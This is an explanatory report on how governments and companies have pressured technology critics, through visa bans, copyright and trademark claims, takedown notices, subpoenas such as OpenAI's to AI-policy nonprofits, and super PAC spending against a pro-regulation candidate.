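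Recent surveys don't show how many people who test AI models fear legal action. Doe and Whittaker designed theirs as a pilot because threats against security researchers, unlike those against journalists, had received little systematic study. Its results don't separate out people who test AI. The Coalition's 2025 survey, which Samuel describes, covered 91 independent technology researchers on six continents. Nearly nine in ten called funding their biggest challenge, about seven in ten reported concerns about safety, and about six in ten struggled to get basic data. These respondents also study many technologies besides AI models. If AI evaluators resemble them, lack of money probably prevents more research than account bans do.

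### Visa restrictions on researchers and campaigners

On 23 December 2025 US Secretary of State Marco Rubio barred five people from the country, including some whom platforms had fought. He accused the five of leading efforts "to coerce American platforms to censor, demonetize, and suppress American viewpoints they oppose".

| Person | Position | What the government objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Thierry Breton | Former European commissioner | A 2024 letter warning Musk that X faced penalties under European law if it didn't curb illegal content |
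| Imran Ahmed | Chief executive of CCDH | Reports on hate and disinformation, and campaigns urging advertisers and platforms to act on them |
| Clare Melford | Leader of the Global Disinformation Index | Ratings of news sites by their risk of spreading disinformation |
| Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg | HateAid, a German nonprofit group | Helping targets of online abuse to get posts removed and take legal action |

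Rubio had announced the underlying policy in May as a defence of Americans' free speech against foreign officials. An internal memo gave examples such as threatening to arrest people for posts on American platforms, or fining the platforms. By December the State Department was applying the policy more widely. In an internal cable, it told consular officers to check whether applicants for a visa that technology companies often use had worked in fact-checking, content moderation or online safety, and to try to refuse those who had. On 5 December the European Commission fined X about $140 million for breaking transparency rules, and Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people.

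The government's reason fits Breton best, because he had held public office and had warned X of official penalties. It fits the other four much less well, because they could criticise a platform, rate a website, lobby advertisers or help someone complain, but they couldn't fine anyone. Urging a company to spend its advertising money elsewhere is a form of persuasion, and X was free to answer it. Such pressure can still hurt a website, and a site that loses money after a poor rating may reasonably object.

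Ahmed was a permanent resident of the United States, so he faced deportation as well as exclusion. He sued, and on 25 December a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025) reports that Ahmed accused officials of using immigration law to punish research and advocacy.

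The Coalition for Independent Technology Research brought a wider challenge in March 2026. The government defended the policy as targeting conduct, not speech, and asked the court to defer to its judgement on immigration and foreign affairs. Its lawyer said that someone with no link to a foreign government who merely argued for content moderation "has nothing to fear from this policy". When the court asked how this fitted the five people named in December, the lawyer said the government didn't have the full records before it and it would be unfair to judge the policy by those five.

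Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy on 14 July. He found that it probably violated the First Amendment because it burdened people who favoured more moderation, while foreigners who called for less had no comparable reason to worry. He also noted that the government had not linked any of the private researchers and campaigners to the use of foreign state power.

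The court record also contains unusually direct evidence that researchers kept quiet. Members who weren't US citizens declined to put their names on the Coalition's research report, and some asked the group to remove them from its website. Others stayed away from its 2025 meeting in Berlin because they feared border officers wouldn't let them back into the United States. Emma Briant, a British academic at Notre Dame, said in a sworn statement that the policy had led her to censor her writing and public speaking. The Coalition suspended its events in the United States and split its annual meeting in two, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars.

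The government dismissed these fears as anxiety. The witnesses had an interest in describing serious harm, because the Coalition had to show an injury to sue. But the court noted that the government had already acted against the leaders of two member organisations and had said it was ready to add more names. This gave the fear a more specific basis than most surveys of legal worry can show. The evidence is weaker on scale. The Coalition has about 500 members in 47 countries, but the court's opinion doesn't give the number who changed their research or identify a particular finding that went unpublished.

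This pressure came from a government rather than a company, and it concerned social media rather than AI models. But Herman and Chomsky's definition of flak includes governments, and an AI researcher on a visa could draw the same lesson from the list. Someone who tests chatbots for false claims about elections might reasonably wonder whether an official would call that work censorship.

Boasberg's ruling is provisional. It doesn't decide whether the government may exclude or deport any particular person, and the government can still act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress speech in the United States. The two sides argued for months over how much of the policy the suspension covered, and the court sided with the Coalition on a disputed paragraph on 4 November, according to the list of filings on *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, a page by the Knight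 First Amendment Institute, one of the groups representing the Coalition. Boasberg had refused a separate order against retaliation, partly because the suspension reduced the immediate risk. A noncitizen researcher who now returns to public work is therefore relying on a temporary order.

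## Copyright and trademark claims, and complaints to web hosts

When X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over scraping, it didn't have to prove that the group's reports were false. Copyright, trademark and confidentiality claims give a company the same advantage. A critic who wants to show how software works usually has to reproduce material the company owns, such as a screenshot, a few lines of code or a training video. If the company sues over the copying, the critic can't win just by proving that the criticism was accurate. Accuracy can even count against the critic in a confidentiality case, because the claim assumes that the information is genuine.

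Companies can also use these claims to get material removed quickly. Judges are reluctant to stop a defendant from speaking before a libel trial, but they more readily stop someone from sharing confidential documents, because a trial can't make the documents secret again. In urgent cases, they may do so before the defendant knows about the lawsuit. Often the company doesn't need a judge, since many web hosts and social networks remove material first and hear from the critic afterwards.

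Companies also need these remedies against rivals who copy their code and criminals who build fake login pages displaying their logos. If a host took a month to act on a fake login page, the criminals could keep collecting passwords during that time.

### Proctorio v. Linkletter

Proctorio, an American company, sells software that monitors students through their computers while they take exams at home. Its algorithms flag behaviour that looks abnormal. In June 2020 Ian Linkletter, a learning technology specialist at the University of British Columbia (UBC), objected to how Proctorio and its chief executive had handled a student's complaint. He then argued on Twitter that the software distressed and harmed students.

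*Linkletter v. Proctorio, Incorporated*, a British Columbia Court of Appeal judgment by Fenlon (2023), gives the fullest account of what followed. On 23 August Linkletter created a test course with himself as instructor and used that status to enter Proctorio's help pages for teachers. The pages contained training videos that Proctorio kept on YouTube as "unlisted", so only people with the link could watch them. Over the next two days he posted links to seven of them. Proctorio disabled the links as soon as it noticed, and on 29 August he posted a screenshot showing that they no longer worked.

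Proctorio sued Linkletter on 1 September, alleging breach of confidence, copyright infringement and circumvention of a technical lock on copyrighted material. The next day, without notifying him, a court granted an interim injunction, a temporary order that applies until the judges decide the case. It forbade him to download or share information from Proctorio's platform, or to encourage others to do so. He learned of the lawsuit from a newspaper reporter, according to Vice's *An Exam Surveillance Company Is Trying to Silence Critics With Lawsuits*.

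Proctorio's chief executive, Mike Olsen, said the order was meant only to protect confidential information. "We are not after money; we do not want to silence critics," he said in a statement quoted in Vice's *Proctorio Is Doubling Down on Lawsuits Against Its Critics*. The company's law firm, Fasken, gives a similar account in *Proctorio asserts legal claim to protect confidential and copyrighted content* (2024), which describes the main aim as a permanent ban on sharing the material.

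That October Linkletter asked the court to dismiss the suit under British Columbia's anti-SLAPP law and to make Proctorio pay all his legal costs (*Notice of Application*, 2020). In March 2022 Justice Warren Milman dismissed the claims about the technical lock and the screenshot but allowed the claims over the seven links to proceed. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision in April 2023. In January 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada refused Linkletter permission to appeal further and ordered him to pay costs (*Judgment*, 2024).

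### Why the courts let the claims proceed

None of these judges decided that Linkletter had broken the law. To survive his application, Proctorio had to show grounds to believe that its claims had substantial merit and that he had no valid defence, which is less than it would have to prove at trial. It also had to show harm serious enough to outweigh the public interest in protecting what he had posted.

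The confidentiality claim depended partly on how secret the videos were. Much of their content was already online, including in a demonstration by the textbook publisher McGraw Hill. But Milman found that a reader would have had to gather it from many places, and Proctorio pointed out there was no evidence that three of the seven videos were available elsewhere.

Proctorio also had to show that Linkletter had a duty to keep the links private. One of its directors testified that new users had to accept the terms of service before entering its training site. Linkletter did not recall whether he had done so. In his posts, he had encouraged other people to sign on as instructors from "a computer you can torch", and Milman took this as a sign that Linkletter knew the company wanted to keep the videos from the public.

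The evidence of harm was much weaker. Proctorio said students could use the videos to cheat and competitors could use them to copy its methods, but Milman called both risks theoretical. He accepted only that Linkletter had weakened the separation between the company's material for instructors and what everyone else could see.

The copyright claim raised the newer question of whether posting a link to an unlisted video publishes it or only tells people where it is. A law firm's summary, Cassels' *Supreme Court of British Columbia Dismisses First Anti-SLAPP Motion* (2022), says that Milman's ruling "confirms" that sharing a link can infringe copyright. Fenlon was more cautious a year later, calling this a novel question that the court shouldn't rule out so early in a case.

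Both courts relied heavily on the view that Linkletter could have made his criticism just as forcefully without the videos. This is more convincing for his opinions than for his evidence, because a university administrator can dismiss an employee's description of the software as exaggerated but can't easily dismiss the company's own training video. Milman was more persuasive in saying that Linkletter shared more than he needed to, since one or two videos might have made the point.

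Fenlon wrote that Milman had in effect found "relatively little weight on either side of the scales". Although that was a modest basis for a lawsuit, the case continued for another two and a half years after the appeal.

### Five years in court

Linkletter told Vice that he had spent all his personal and emergency savings on the first part of his defence. By February 2022, nearly 1,000 people had since donated almost $86,000, according to EdSurge's *A Proctoring Company Tried to Sue an Edtech Critic* (2022). In June 2021, Linkletter (2021) announced that the university's staff association had agreed to pay for his defence from then on. Few people who criticise a software company on social media could count on that much help.

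An anti-SLAPP law is supposed to end a weak case early, but Linkletter waited 17 months for a ruling on his application. Proctorio was responsible for only some of the delay. *Stories tagged "Proctorio"* (2025), a list of reports by UBC's student newspaper, The Ubyssey, shows that the first hearing was postponed because Proctorio wanted to add evidence, which the court refused to allow. The second was postponed because one of Proctorio's lawyers was on medical leave, and the third because the court couldn't find a judge.

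The two sides settled in November 2025. The terms are confidential, but Friesen (2025) reported in *Former UBC employee and exam monitoring software company settle lawsuit* that both sides said no money changed hands. A lasting injunction prevents Linkletter from sharing the company's materials.

The public lost access to the seven videos within hours of Linkletter's posts, before any court was involved, and Proctorio never made them public again. In terms of the four stages between a harm and the public, availability was lost permanently, but the loss was limited because people could piece together much of the content from other sources.

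The injunction may also have stopped Linkletter from publishing some things, although Milman found that the lawsuit had not constrained legitimate criticism, and Linkletter kept criticising Proctorio. The original order was too broad, so Milman narrowed it to make clear that Linkletter could share anything he had obtained from a public source. The Ubyssey's *Linkletter considering appeal after anti-SLAPP application against Proctorio lawsuit mostly refused* quotes Linkletter calling the change an "enormous relief" because he no longer had to worry about discussing how the software worked. He had probably been more careful than he needed to be for the 18 months before that.

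Despite the case, the university acted on complaints about this kind of software. On 17 March 2021, six months after Proctorio sued, the Senate of UBC's Vancouver campus told faculties to stop using tools that record students automatically and analyse the recordings with algorithms. Bates (2021), in *Message to the community regarding Senate vote*, said the decision followed much discussion with students and staff. The rule allowed an exception where an outside accreditation body required the software. The university's Okanagan campus adopted the same rule eight days later, as UBC Okanagan (2021) announced. Criticism of the software clearly reached the people who could restrict its use, though the vote doesn't show that Linkletter's posts persuaded anyone.

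The lawsuit's effect on other critics is harder to know. Laura Gogia, an education technology analyst, told EdSurge that it had made critics more strategic in public but hadn't stopped them. That is one observer's impression, and anyone would have trouble noticing critics who had gone quiet.

### Notice and takedown

Proctorio could disable Linkletter's links because it controlled the videos, but it could not itself remove tweets by Erik Johnson, a computer engineering student at Miami University in Ohio whose instructors used the software. Johnson had examined the program on his own computer and tweeted links to short excerpts of its code and to a screenshot of a video about how it captures images of students' rooms. Proctorio asked Twitter to remove the tweets under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law.

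That law sets out a procedure called notice and takedown:

1. The copyright owner sends the host a notice identifying the work and the material that allegedly copies it. The sender must declare a good-faith belief that the copying is unauthorised and swear, under penalty of perjury, to be acting for the owner.
2. The host removes the material promptly and tells the user. It could refuse, but a host that complies is protected from liability for the user's infringement.
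3. The user can send a counter-notice swearing to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. It must include the user's name, address and telephone number, and the user's consent to the authority of a federal court.
4. The host forwards the counter-notice to the copyright owner. It then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner has sued the user.

A critic can first contest the removal by filing a counter-notice, after the material is already down. A delay of two or three weeks matters little for a technical paper but a lot for a post about next week's council vote. Anonymous critics also have to give the company their name and address, so some with a good defence may prefer to leave their posts down.

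The usual defence is fair use, which allows people to copy parts of a work for purposes such as criticism. A user can also sue for damages if a company knowingly made a false claim of infringement. This is difficult to prove because a company that sincerely misjudged fair use didn't knowingly make a false claim.

Twitter restored the tweets after Johnson filed a counter-notice, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued Proctorio on his behalf. Proctorio responded with claims that his advocacy had damaged its reputation and interfered with its business. A year after Johnson sued, both sides dropped their claims and the tweets stayed up, so the public lost access to them only temporarily.

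The settlement also produced a joint statement, which Proctorio published as *LEGAL UPDATE*. In it, Johnson accepted that some of his comments had been imprecise. The statement says that the software collects data only during tests and detects faces without recognising whose they are. It also says that Johnson's remark about "racist algorithms" relied on a flawed blog post that tested no webcam images.

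Proctorio later wrote in *No Social Media Magic* that it had taken litigation to set the record straight. These corrections are specific, and the one about webcam images is a serious objection to the test, but they have nothing to do with who owned the code excerpts. Proctorio could have published them without asking Twitter to remove anything. The statement was also negotiated, so Johnson's agreement to it is weaker evidence than an independent test of the software would be.

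### Flock Safety's letter to DeFlock

Flock Safety sells American police forces cameras that read licence plates and record features such as a car's make and colour. Will Freeman runs DeFlock, a website where volunteers map the cameras of Flock and its competitors. Residents who want to question the cameras first need to know where they are, although a map doesn't show that the cameras do harm.

On 30 January 2025 Flock's lawyer, Matz (2025), demanded that Freeman stop using the name "DeFlock" and confirm within five days that he had. The letter objected to the name, not the map, and said Flock didn't object to "the free dissemination of truthful information". It argued that visitors would assume every camera on the map was Flock's and blame Flock for security flaws in other companies' products.

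Flock mainly accused Freeman of trademark dilution, a claim that the owner of a famous trademark can make even when nobody is confused. Dilution by blurring means weakening the link between a name and its owner's products, and dilution by tarnishment means damaging the name's reputation. Flock also accused Freeman of false advertising, but not of ordinary trademark infringement, which generally requires that customers are likely to be confused.

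EFF (2025) replied for Freeman two weeks later and refused every demand. Federal dilution law exempts noncommercial uses of a trademark and criticism of its owner, and Freeman's use was both. The law also protects only names that the general public widely recognises, and EFF said Flock's wasn't one. The false-advertising provision covers only commercial advertising, and DeFlock wasn't selling anything. No court ruled on the dispute, but the exemption for criticism closely fits a site called DeFlock.

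Flock had a better argument about accuracy. EFF counted more than 16,000 cameras on the map at the time, and just over a third were Flock's, so someone who knew only the site's name could easily assume they all were. Labelling each camera by brand would fix that. Flock's complaint about security was weaker. 404 Media's *Flock Threatens Open Source Developer Mapping Its Surveillance Cameras* reported that DeFlock's front page linked to an article about a flaw in Motorola's cameras. The page named Motorola and made no claim about the security of Flock's cameras.

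Freeman kept the name, and the public lost nothing. By autumn 2026 the map listed more than 142,000 cameras, 81% of them Flock's, according to Carscoops' *Researcher Maps 300,000 Flock Devices, Then Flock Tries To Take It Down* (2026). The map grew partly because the cameras spread, and publicity about the letter may also have helped. Freeman had a lawyer who specialised in this area. A volunteer without one might have given up the name within the five days.

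### Complaints about police search records

A trademark owner can also complain to the company that hosts a critic's website. The 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act doesn't cover trademarks, fraud or personal information, so the host decides such complaints under its own terms of service. The critic has no statutory right to a counter-notice, and the host has no legal deadline for restoring the site. A small customer may pay the host only a few dollars a month, so investigating a complaint carefully can cost the host more than it earns from that customer.

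H.C. van Pelt runs Have I Been Flocked, a site that publishes records of police searches in Flock's system. In December 2025 a cybersecurity company called Cyble complained about the site to its host, Cloudflare. In the complaint, which van Pelt quotes in *Flock and Cyble* (2025), Cyble accused the site of "wrongfully using our client's registered trademark in the fake web page" to deceive the public. On 16 December Cloudflare placed a phishing warning page in front of the site.

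Van Pelt appealed and moved the site to Hetzner, a German host. Cyble then complained to Hetzner that the site was releasing sensitive information obtained from Flock. In a further complaint, which van Pelt reproduced in *Flock and Cyble Inc. Pile on the Allegations*, Cyble said that the site endangered police officers.

But Flock had already told its customers, in an email of 8 December, that such websites appeared to be using public records that police agencies had released. Van Pelt sent the email to Cloudflare, which found "insufficient evidence of a violation" and removed the restriction on 8 January, according to *Flock's Censorship Gambit Fails at Cloudflare (Part V)* (2026). Hetzner kept the site online throughout.

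Nearly everything outsiders know about this dispute comes from van Pelt's own site. Van Pelt blames Flock for the complaints and suggests that the company used Cyble to avoid being sued, but offers no evidence of that motive. In December van Pelt conceded that nobody had confirmed Flock was Cyble's customer. Cloudflare's messages are better evidence, and they show that it restricted a website critical of Flock for 23 days because of a phishing accusation. The move to Hetzner kept the site online while Cloudflare considered the appeal, so readers probably lost little access to the records.

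Van Pelt's timeline includes an FBI email of 11 December telling agencies that Flock would remove officers' usernames from future audit records. The FBI and Flock may have had good reason for this, since hostile readers could use the names to find individual officers. But EFF notes that police have used licence-plate readers to spy on former partners, and without usernames an outsider will find it much harder to notice one officer repeatedly searching for the same car. The change is less visible than Cyble's complaints and may last longer, since it has no end date. If Flock made it because of sites like van Pelt's, it also restricted research more than those complaints did.

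### The map of Flock's devices

On 23 September 2026, the day of a Senate hearing on Flock, security researcher Joshua Michael published a more detailed map, which showed over 300,000 devices. He said he had found an access token on a public Flock website that let anyone query the company's device records without logging in. He reported the problem to Flock in November 2025 and downloaded the data that December.

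A day later Doppel, a security company that said it was acting for Flock, sent him a trademark complaint. Carscoops reports that Doppel said his use of Flock's name could confuse customers and asked for the site's removal, although the site stated prominently that it had no connection with Flock. Flock had a more reasonable concern about someone downloading its internal records and publishing the location of equipment near federal buildings. A trademark complaint didn't require Flock to argue that point or explain why anyone could access the records.

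*Flock Forces Website Showing Camera Locations To Shut Down, Because 'Transparency Matters'* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the site had shut down by 28 September, though the Internet Archive had kept a copy. The map had been available at its own address for less than a week.

Some coverage of the map had wrongly suggested that Flock operated about twice as many cameras as it admitted. DeFlock The USA, a campaign site that opposes the cameras, corrected this in *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026) by going through Michael's data, which was still openly available, row by row. The larger figure included 41,281 cameras that Flock had only planned and 18,939 that it had taken out of service. Without these, 123,638 remained, close to the "more than 120,000" that Flock had stated publicly. Flock could easily have rebutted the claim itself, and anyone could have checked its rebuttal against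 the data.

DeFlock The USA also calculated that volunteers had already mapped the equivalent of 93% of those cameras by walking or driving past them. The true share is probably lower, because the volunteers' count was nine months newer than Michael's data and Flock may have installed more cameras in between. Even so, most camera locations were available elsewhere when Michael's site closed. The volunteers' map could not replace his data on other equipment, including 15,807 acoustic sensors in service. Residents who knew about the cameras in their town may not have known that it had microphones too, and after the site closed they needed the archived copy or the raw data to find out.

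## Subpoenas and political spending against campaigners and legislators

The trademark complaint against Joshua Michael sought the removal of his map of Flock's devices. A company that subpoenas a critic is demanding the critic's files, not a removal or correction, and it can demand files from people it has never accused of wrongdoing.

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. The groups called this intimidation. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. That summer, technology investors and executives started a political fund to oppose politicians who wanted stricter rules on AI.

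### How a subpoena burdens people nobody has accused

During discovery in a US federal lawsuit, each side can demand evidence from the other and from outsiders. A lawyer for either side can sign a subpoena without first asking a judge. The recipient must preserve anything relevant, including text messages, and usually needs legal advice. For a group, complying means searching years of correspondence, reading what it finds and working out which documents the law allows it to withhold. If it refuses, it must formally object in writing or ask a court to cancel the subpoena.

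Objecting to a subpoena is often the cheaper choice, because the other side must then ask a judge to order the release of the documents. If it never does, the matter usually ends. But someone served at home may not know this.

Being accurate helps a critic little in fighting a subpoena, as with a copyright claim. The recipient can only argue that the requested documents are irrelevant, that the law protects them, or that finding them would take too much work.

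### What OpenAI demanded

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it was restructuring its business as a for-profit company. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, had sued to stop the change. In counterclaims that April, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of trying to destroy it through attacks in the press, harassing legal claims and a $97.4 billion "sham bid" for its assets.

The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, has one employee, its founder Tyler Johnston. It helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on how OpenAI had changed since its nonprofit days, and organised an open letter about the restructuring that more than 10,000 people signed. Field (2025) reports in The Verge article *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that a process server came to Johnston's home in Oklahoma on 19 August. OpenAI wanted to know who had funded the group, how much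 each donor had given and when. It also demanded every document and message the group had about OpenAI's governance and structure.

Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees, had campaigned for SB 53, a California law that makes developers of the most advanced models publish safety plans and report serious incidents. At dinnertime, a sheriff's deputy served Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena from OpenAI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published all nine requests to Encode. *OpenAI #15*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi that is hostile to the company, reproduces them.

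| Subject of the request | Whose involvement it covered |
|---|---|
| Encode's founding | Musk and his associates |
| Encode's advocacy about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute |
| Messages about OpenAI or the lawsuit | The same four |
| Donations, loans and investments | Musk and his associates |
| The open letter to OpenAI | Musk and his associates |
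| Bids for OpenAI or its assets | Anyone |
| Encode's funding | Every donor, with dates and amounts |
| OpenAI's governance and any change to it | Anyone |
| SB 53 and its possible effect on OpenAI | Anyone |

Calvin says Encode had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, so it could answer most of the first five requests in a sentence. The last two were far more intrusive, covering Encode's private conversations with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees at a time when the legislature was still debating SB 53.

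The other recipients Field names are Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the San Francisco Foundation, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Ekō. OpenAI reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two more California bills, one of which might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* that NBC News also counted at least seven recipients.

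### Whether Musk explains the requests

Kwon's explanation is strongest for Encode. The group had filed an amicus brief, a submission by an outsider to the case, that supported some of Musk's arguments. Kwon said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that OpenAI wanted to know whether the group was working with a competitor. A company that believes a billionaire rival is campaigning against it has good reason to ask who funds its other opponents.

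Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against the restructuring, accepted part of this argument. In remarks that thezvi quotes, Page said the counterclaims entitled OpenAI to evidence from outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment, if its requests were narrow and well-founded. But he said that three of the other recipients, including The Midas Project, had filed no brief in the case. Like Encode, though, they had campaigned publicly against the restructuring.

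Kwon replied that several groups, some of them "suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had backed Musk's position after he sued. Johnston answered that the Midas Project was 19 months old. That doesn't refute Kwon, because Musk had first sued OpenAI at the end of February 2024, also about 19 months earlier. Johnston's better answer was that the group had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and had publicly written that Musk ran his own AI company so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison".

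OpenAI offered little evidence of a link to Musk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI became suspicious of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity partly because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly couple who owned the house said the company's name came from the street's former name.

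The request about SB 53 fits OpenAI's explanation worst. Kwon said that lawyers normally start by asking for "all documents" and then negotiate the request down, and that OpenAI had not opposed the bill but had offered comments on harmonising it with other rules. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from important parts of the law. Even if OpenAI didn't oppose the bill outright, it could have gained from learning whom Encode was talking to about it.

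The breadth of the requests doesn't prove that OpenAI's leaders planned to frighten anyone. Timothy Lee, a journalist who said he had never seen a company behave like this in 20 years of covering such cases, thought OpenAI might simply have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That could explain the requests, but Kwon kept defending them after the groups complained in public. In a post that Field quotes, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk.

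A federal magistrate judge also objected to how much evidence OpenAI sought in the Musk case. The judge had allowed it to seek evidence about Musk's attempt to buy the company. *Musk's lawyers try to stop OpenAI obtaining bid documents from Meta* (The Star, 2025) reports that OpenAI then sought documents from Meta because Musk had tried to enlist Zuckerberg in the bid. Musk's lawyers called OpenAI's "expansive discovery" irrelevant to that phase of the case. The judge reconsidered the earlier permission after "having seen the scope of the discovery" OpenAI was attempting (quoted in Field). *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on 29 August the judge blocked further discovery about the bid and Meta's part in it until later.

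Calvin cites the judge's criticism as support for Encode. The criticism suggests that OpenAI was asking for too much, but the order concerned the bid and Meta, so it undermines only some of the nine requests. The order did not cover whether Encode had to disclose its donors or its messages about SB 53.

### What the groups handed over and what it cost them

Encode handed over nothing. It sent OpenAI a formal objection, and Calvin says the company never replied. Kwon said Encode's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest, and that "Discovery is now closed, and that's that". Johnston told The Verge that The Midas Project had so far avoided producing everything OpenAI wanted, so it may have produced some material or none. It is unclear what, if anything, the other groups gave OpenAI.

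In May 2026, a jury rejected Musk's claims in the lawsuit behind the subpoenas because he had filed them too late, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The verdict didn't depend on who funded the nonprofits, though OpenAI couldn't have known that when it sent the subpoenas.

Lawyers represented Encode for free, which Calvin estimated saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Even a bill in the thousands would have been a serious expense for The Midas Project, which had brought in less than $75,000 the year before. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told The Verge that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

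After the subpoena, Johnston also tried to insure The Midas Project against legal claims, but every insurer turned the group down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. The lack of insurance could outlast the case. An uninsured group has to pay for its own defence if anyone sues over its next report, so it has reason to publish less or choose safer subjects. Landymore attributes the refusals to news coverage of the subpoena. If so, Johnston's decision to speak out may have made insurance harder to find.

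Johnston and Calvin kept speaking publicly after they were subpoenaed. Johnston discussed OpenAI's conduct on a podcast, *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics*, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, which had also received a subpoena. Calvin was still criticising the industry's political spending in June 2026. SB 53 and the restructuring both went ahead. California's governor signed the bill in September 2025, and OpenAI completed its restructuring the next month.

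The one delay in disclosure was Calvin's choice. The San Francisco Standard reported in September that OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode, but Calvin waited until the governor had signed SB 53 to reveal that OpenAI had asked for all documents about the bill. He told Goldman he hadn't wanted a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill's merits. Legislators therefore voted without knowing that a company with an interest in the bill had demanded private messages from the bill's supporters.

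Giving interviews is also easier than writing another *OpenAI Files*. The report drew on confidential conversations with former employees and others close to the company, which OpenAI's demand would have covered. A former employee who hears about the demand has a good reason not to talk to the next researcher, and may already have signed confidentiality terms. Johnston can't say how many people never contacted him. Finding out would require testimony from those people, like that of the researchers who withdrew their names from publications because of the US visa restrictions.

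Seven is also only the number of recipients that had come forward by October 2025, so the total may be higher.

### Clearview AI's subpoenas

Four years earlier, Clearview AI had asked for some critics' sources more directly. The company's software matches photographs of faces against billions of images it has copied from the internet. Politico's *'Chilling': Facial recognition firm Clearview AI hits watchdog groups with subpoenas* (2021) reports that in August 2021 the company subpoenaed Open The Government, a transparency coalition; Freddy Martinez, an analyst there; and Lucy Parsons Labs, a police accountability group that Martinez had founded.

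Open The Government had shared its research on police use of Clearview's software with The New York Times, which published several reports on the company in 2020. Clearview wanted the groups' correspondence with journalists about the company and its leaders over the previous four years, and whatever the groups had learned about it through public records requests. Its lawyer said the company was defending itself in a privacy case in Illinois, in which the groups do not appear to have been involved. Clearview didn't answer when Politico asked how the groups' emails to reporters were relevant.

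The subpoenas could make people less willing to help with the next report, even though they couldn't undo those from 2020. American journalists have some legal protection when a court asks for their sources, but it can fail. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, a database of such demands, records that Wired editor Andrew Couts was subpoenaed in a lawsuit against Meta in 2023 to testify about a confidential source. Couts objected, but the database lists the demand as carried out the following month.

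A campaign group that passes documents to a newspaper may not have even that protection. Lisa Rosenberg, executive director of Open The Government, told Politico that journalists would have to worry that "your sources couldn't protect themselves". A company that can't get a reporter's notes by subpoena can still get the correspondence from the source.

Clearview withdrew its subpoenas within days of Politico's article. FedScoop's *Facial recognition contractor Clearview AI withdraws subpoenas served on nonprofit* quotes Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, who said he had reconsidered because of the subpoenas' scope and "my strong view of freedom of the press". The timing suggests publicity also played a part. Publicity didn't have the same effect on OpenAI, perhaps because OpenAI could point to a real dispute with Musk and to Encode's brief in the case, while Clearview had no comparable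 explanation for wanting emails to reporters.

### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. It has raised more than $75 million according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, or more than $100 million according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

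The group threatened to run negative advertisements against candidates whose AI policies would "stifle innovation" or help China. In November 2025 it named Alex Bores as its main target. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, had worked on the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The group also promised to oppose other politicians who played "political games" with American leadership in AI. The campaign therefore aimed both to keep Bores out of Congress and to discourage others from following his example.

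Bores narrowly lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member, who won 39% of the vote. Leading the Future had spent $8 million against Bores, while groups that want stricter rules had spent more than $18 million supporting him. About $12 million of that support came from Public First Action, a super PAC network with ties to the AI company Anthropic. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts the pro-Bores total at $19 million.

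People involved in the industry's political campaigns drew different conclusions. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Politico that supporters of regulation were spinning an embarrassing defeat. Calvin argued that Leading the Future had made Bores famous. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the group got involved and had finished only a few thousand votes short. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that the group might have done better to support Bores, because Lasher also wants a moratorium on new data centres.

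None of them can show how many votes the $8 million changed. Candidates often rise in the polls as voters learn who they are. Calvin's group had also been in a legal dispute with OpenAI. Lasher was expected to win anyway, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support him. Together with Leading the Future's spending, that brought outside money against Bores or for Lasher to about $18 million, roughly what other groups spent supporting Bores. Because the two sides spent about the same amount, the result can't show whether money from the AI industry beats money from its critics.

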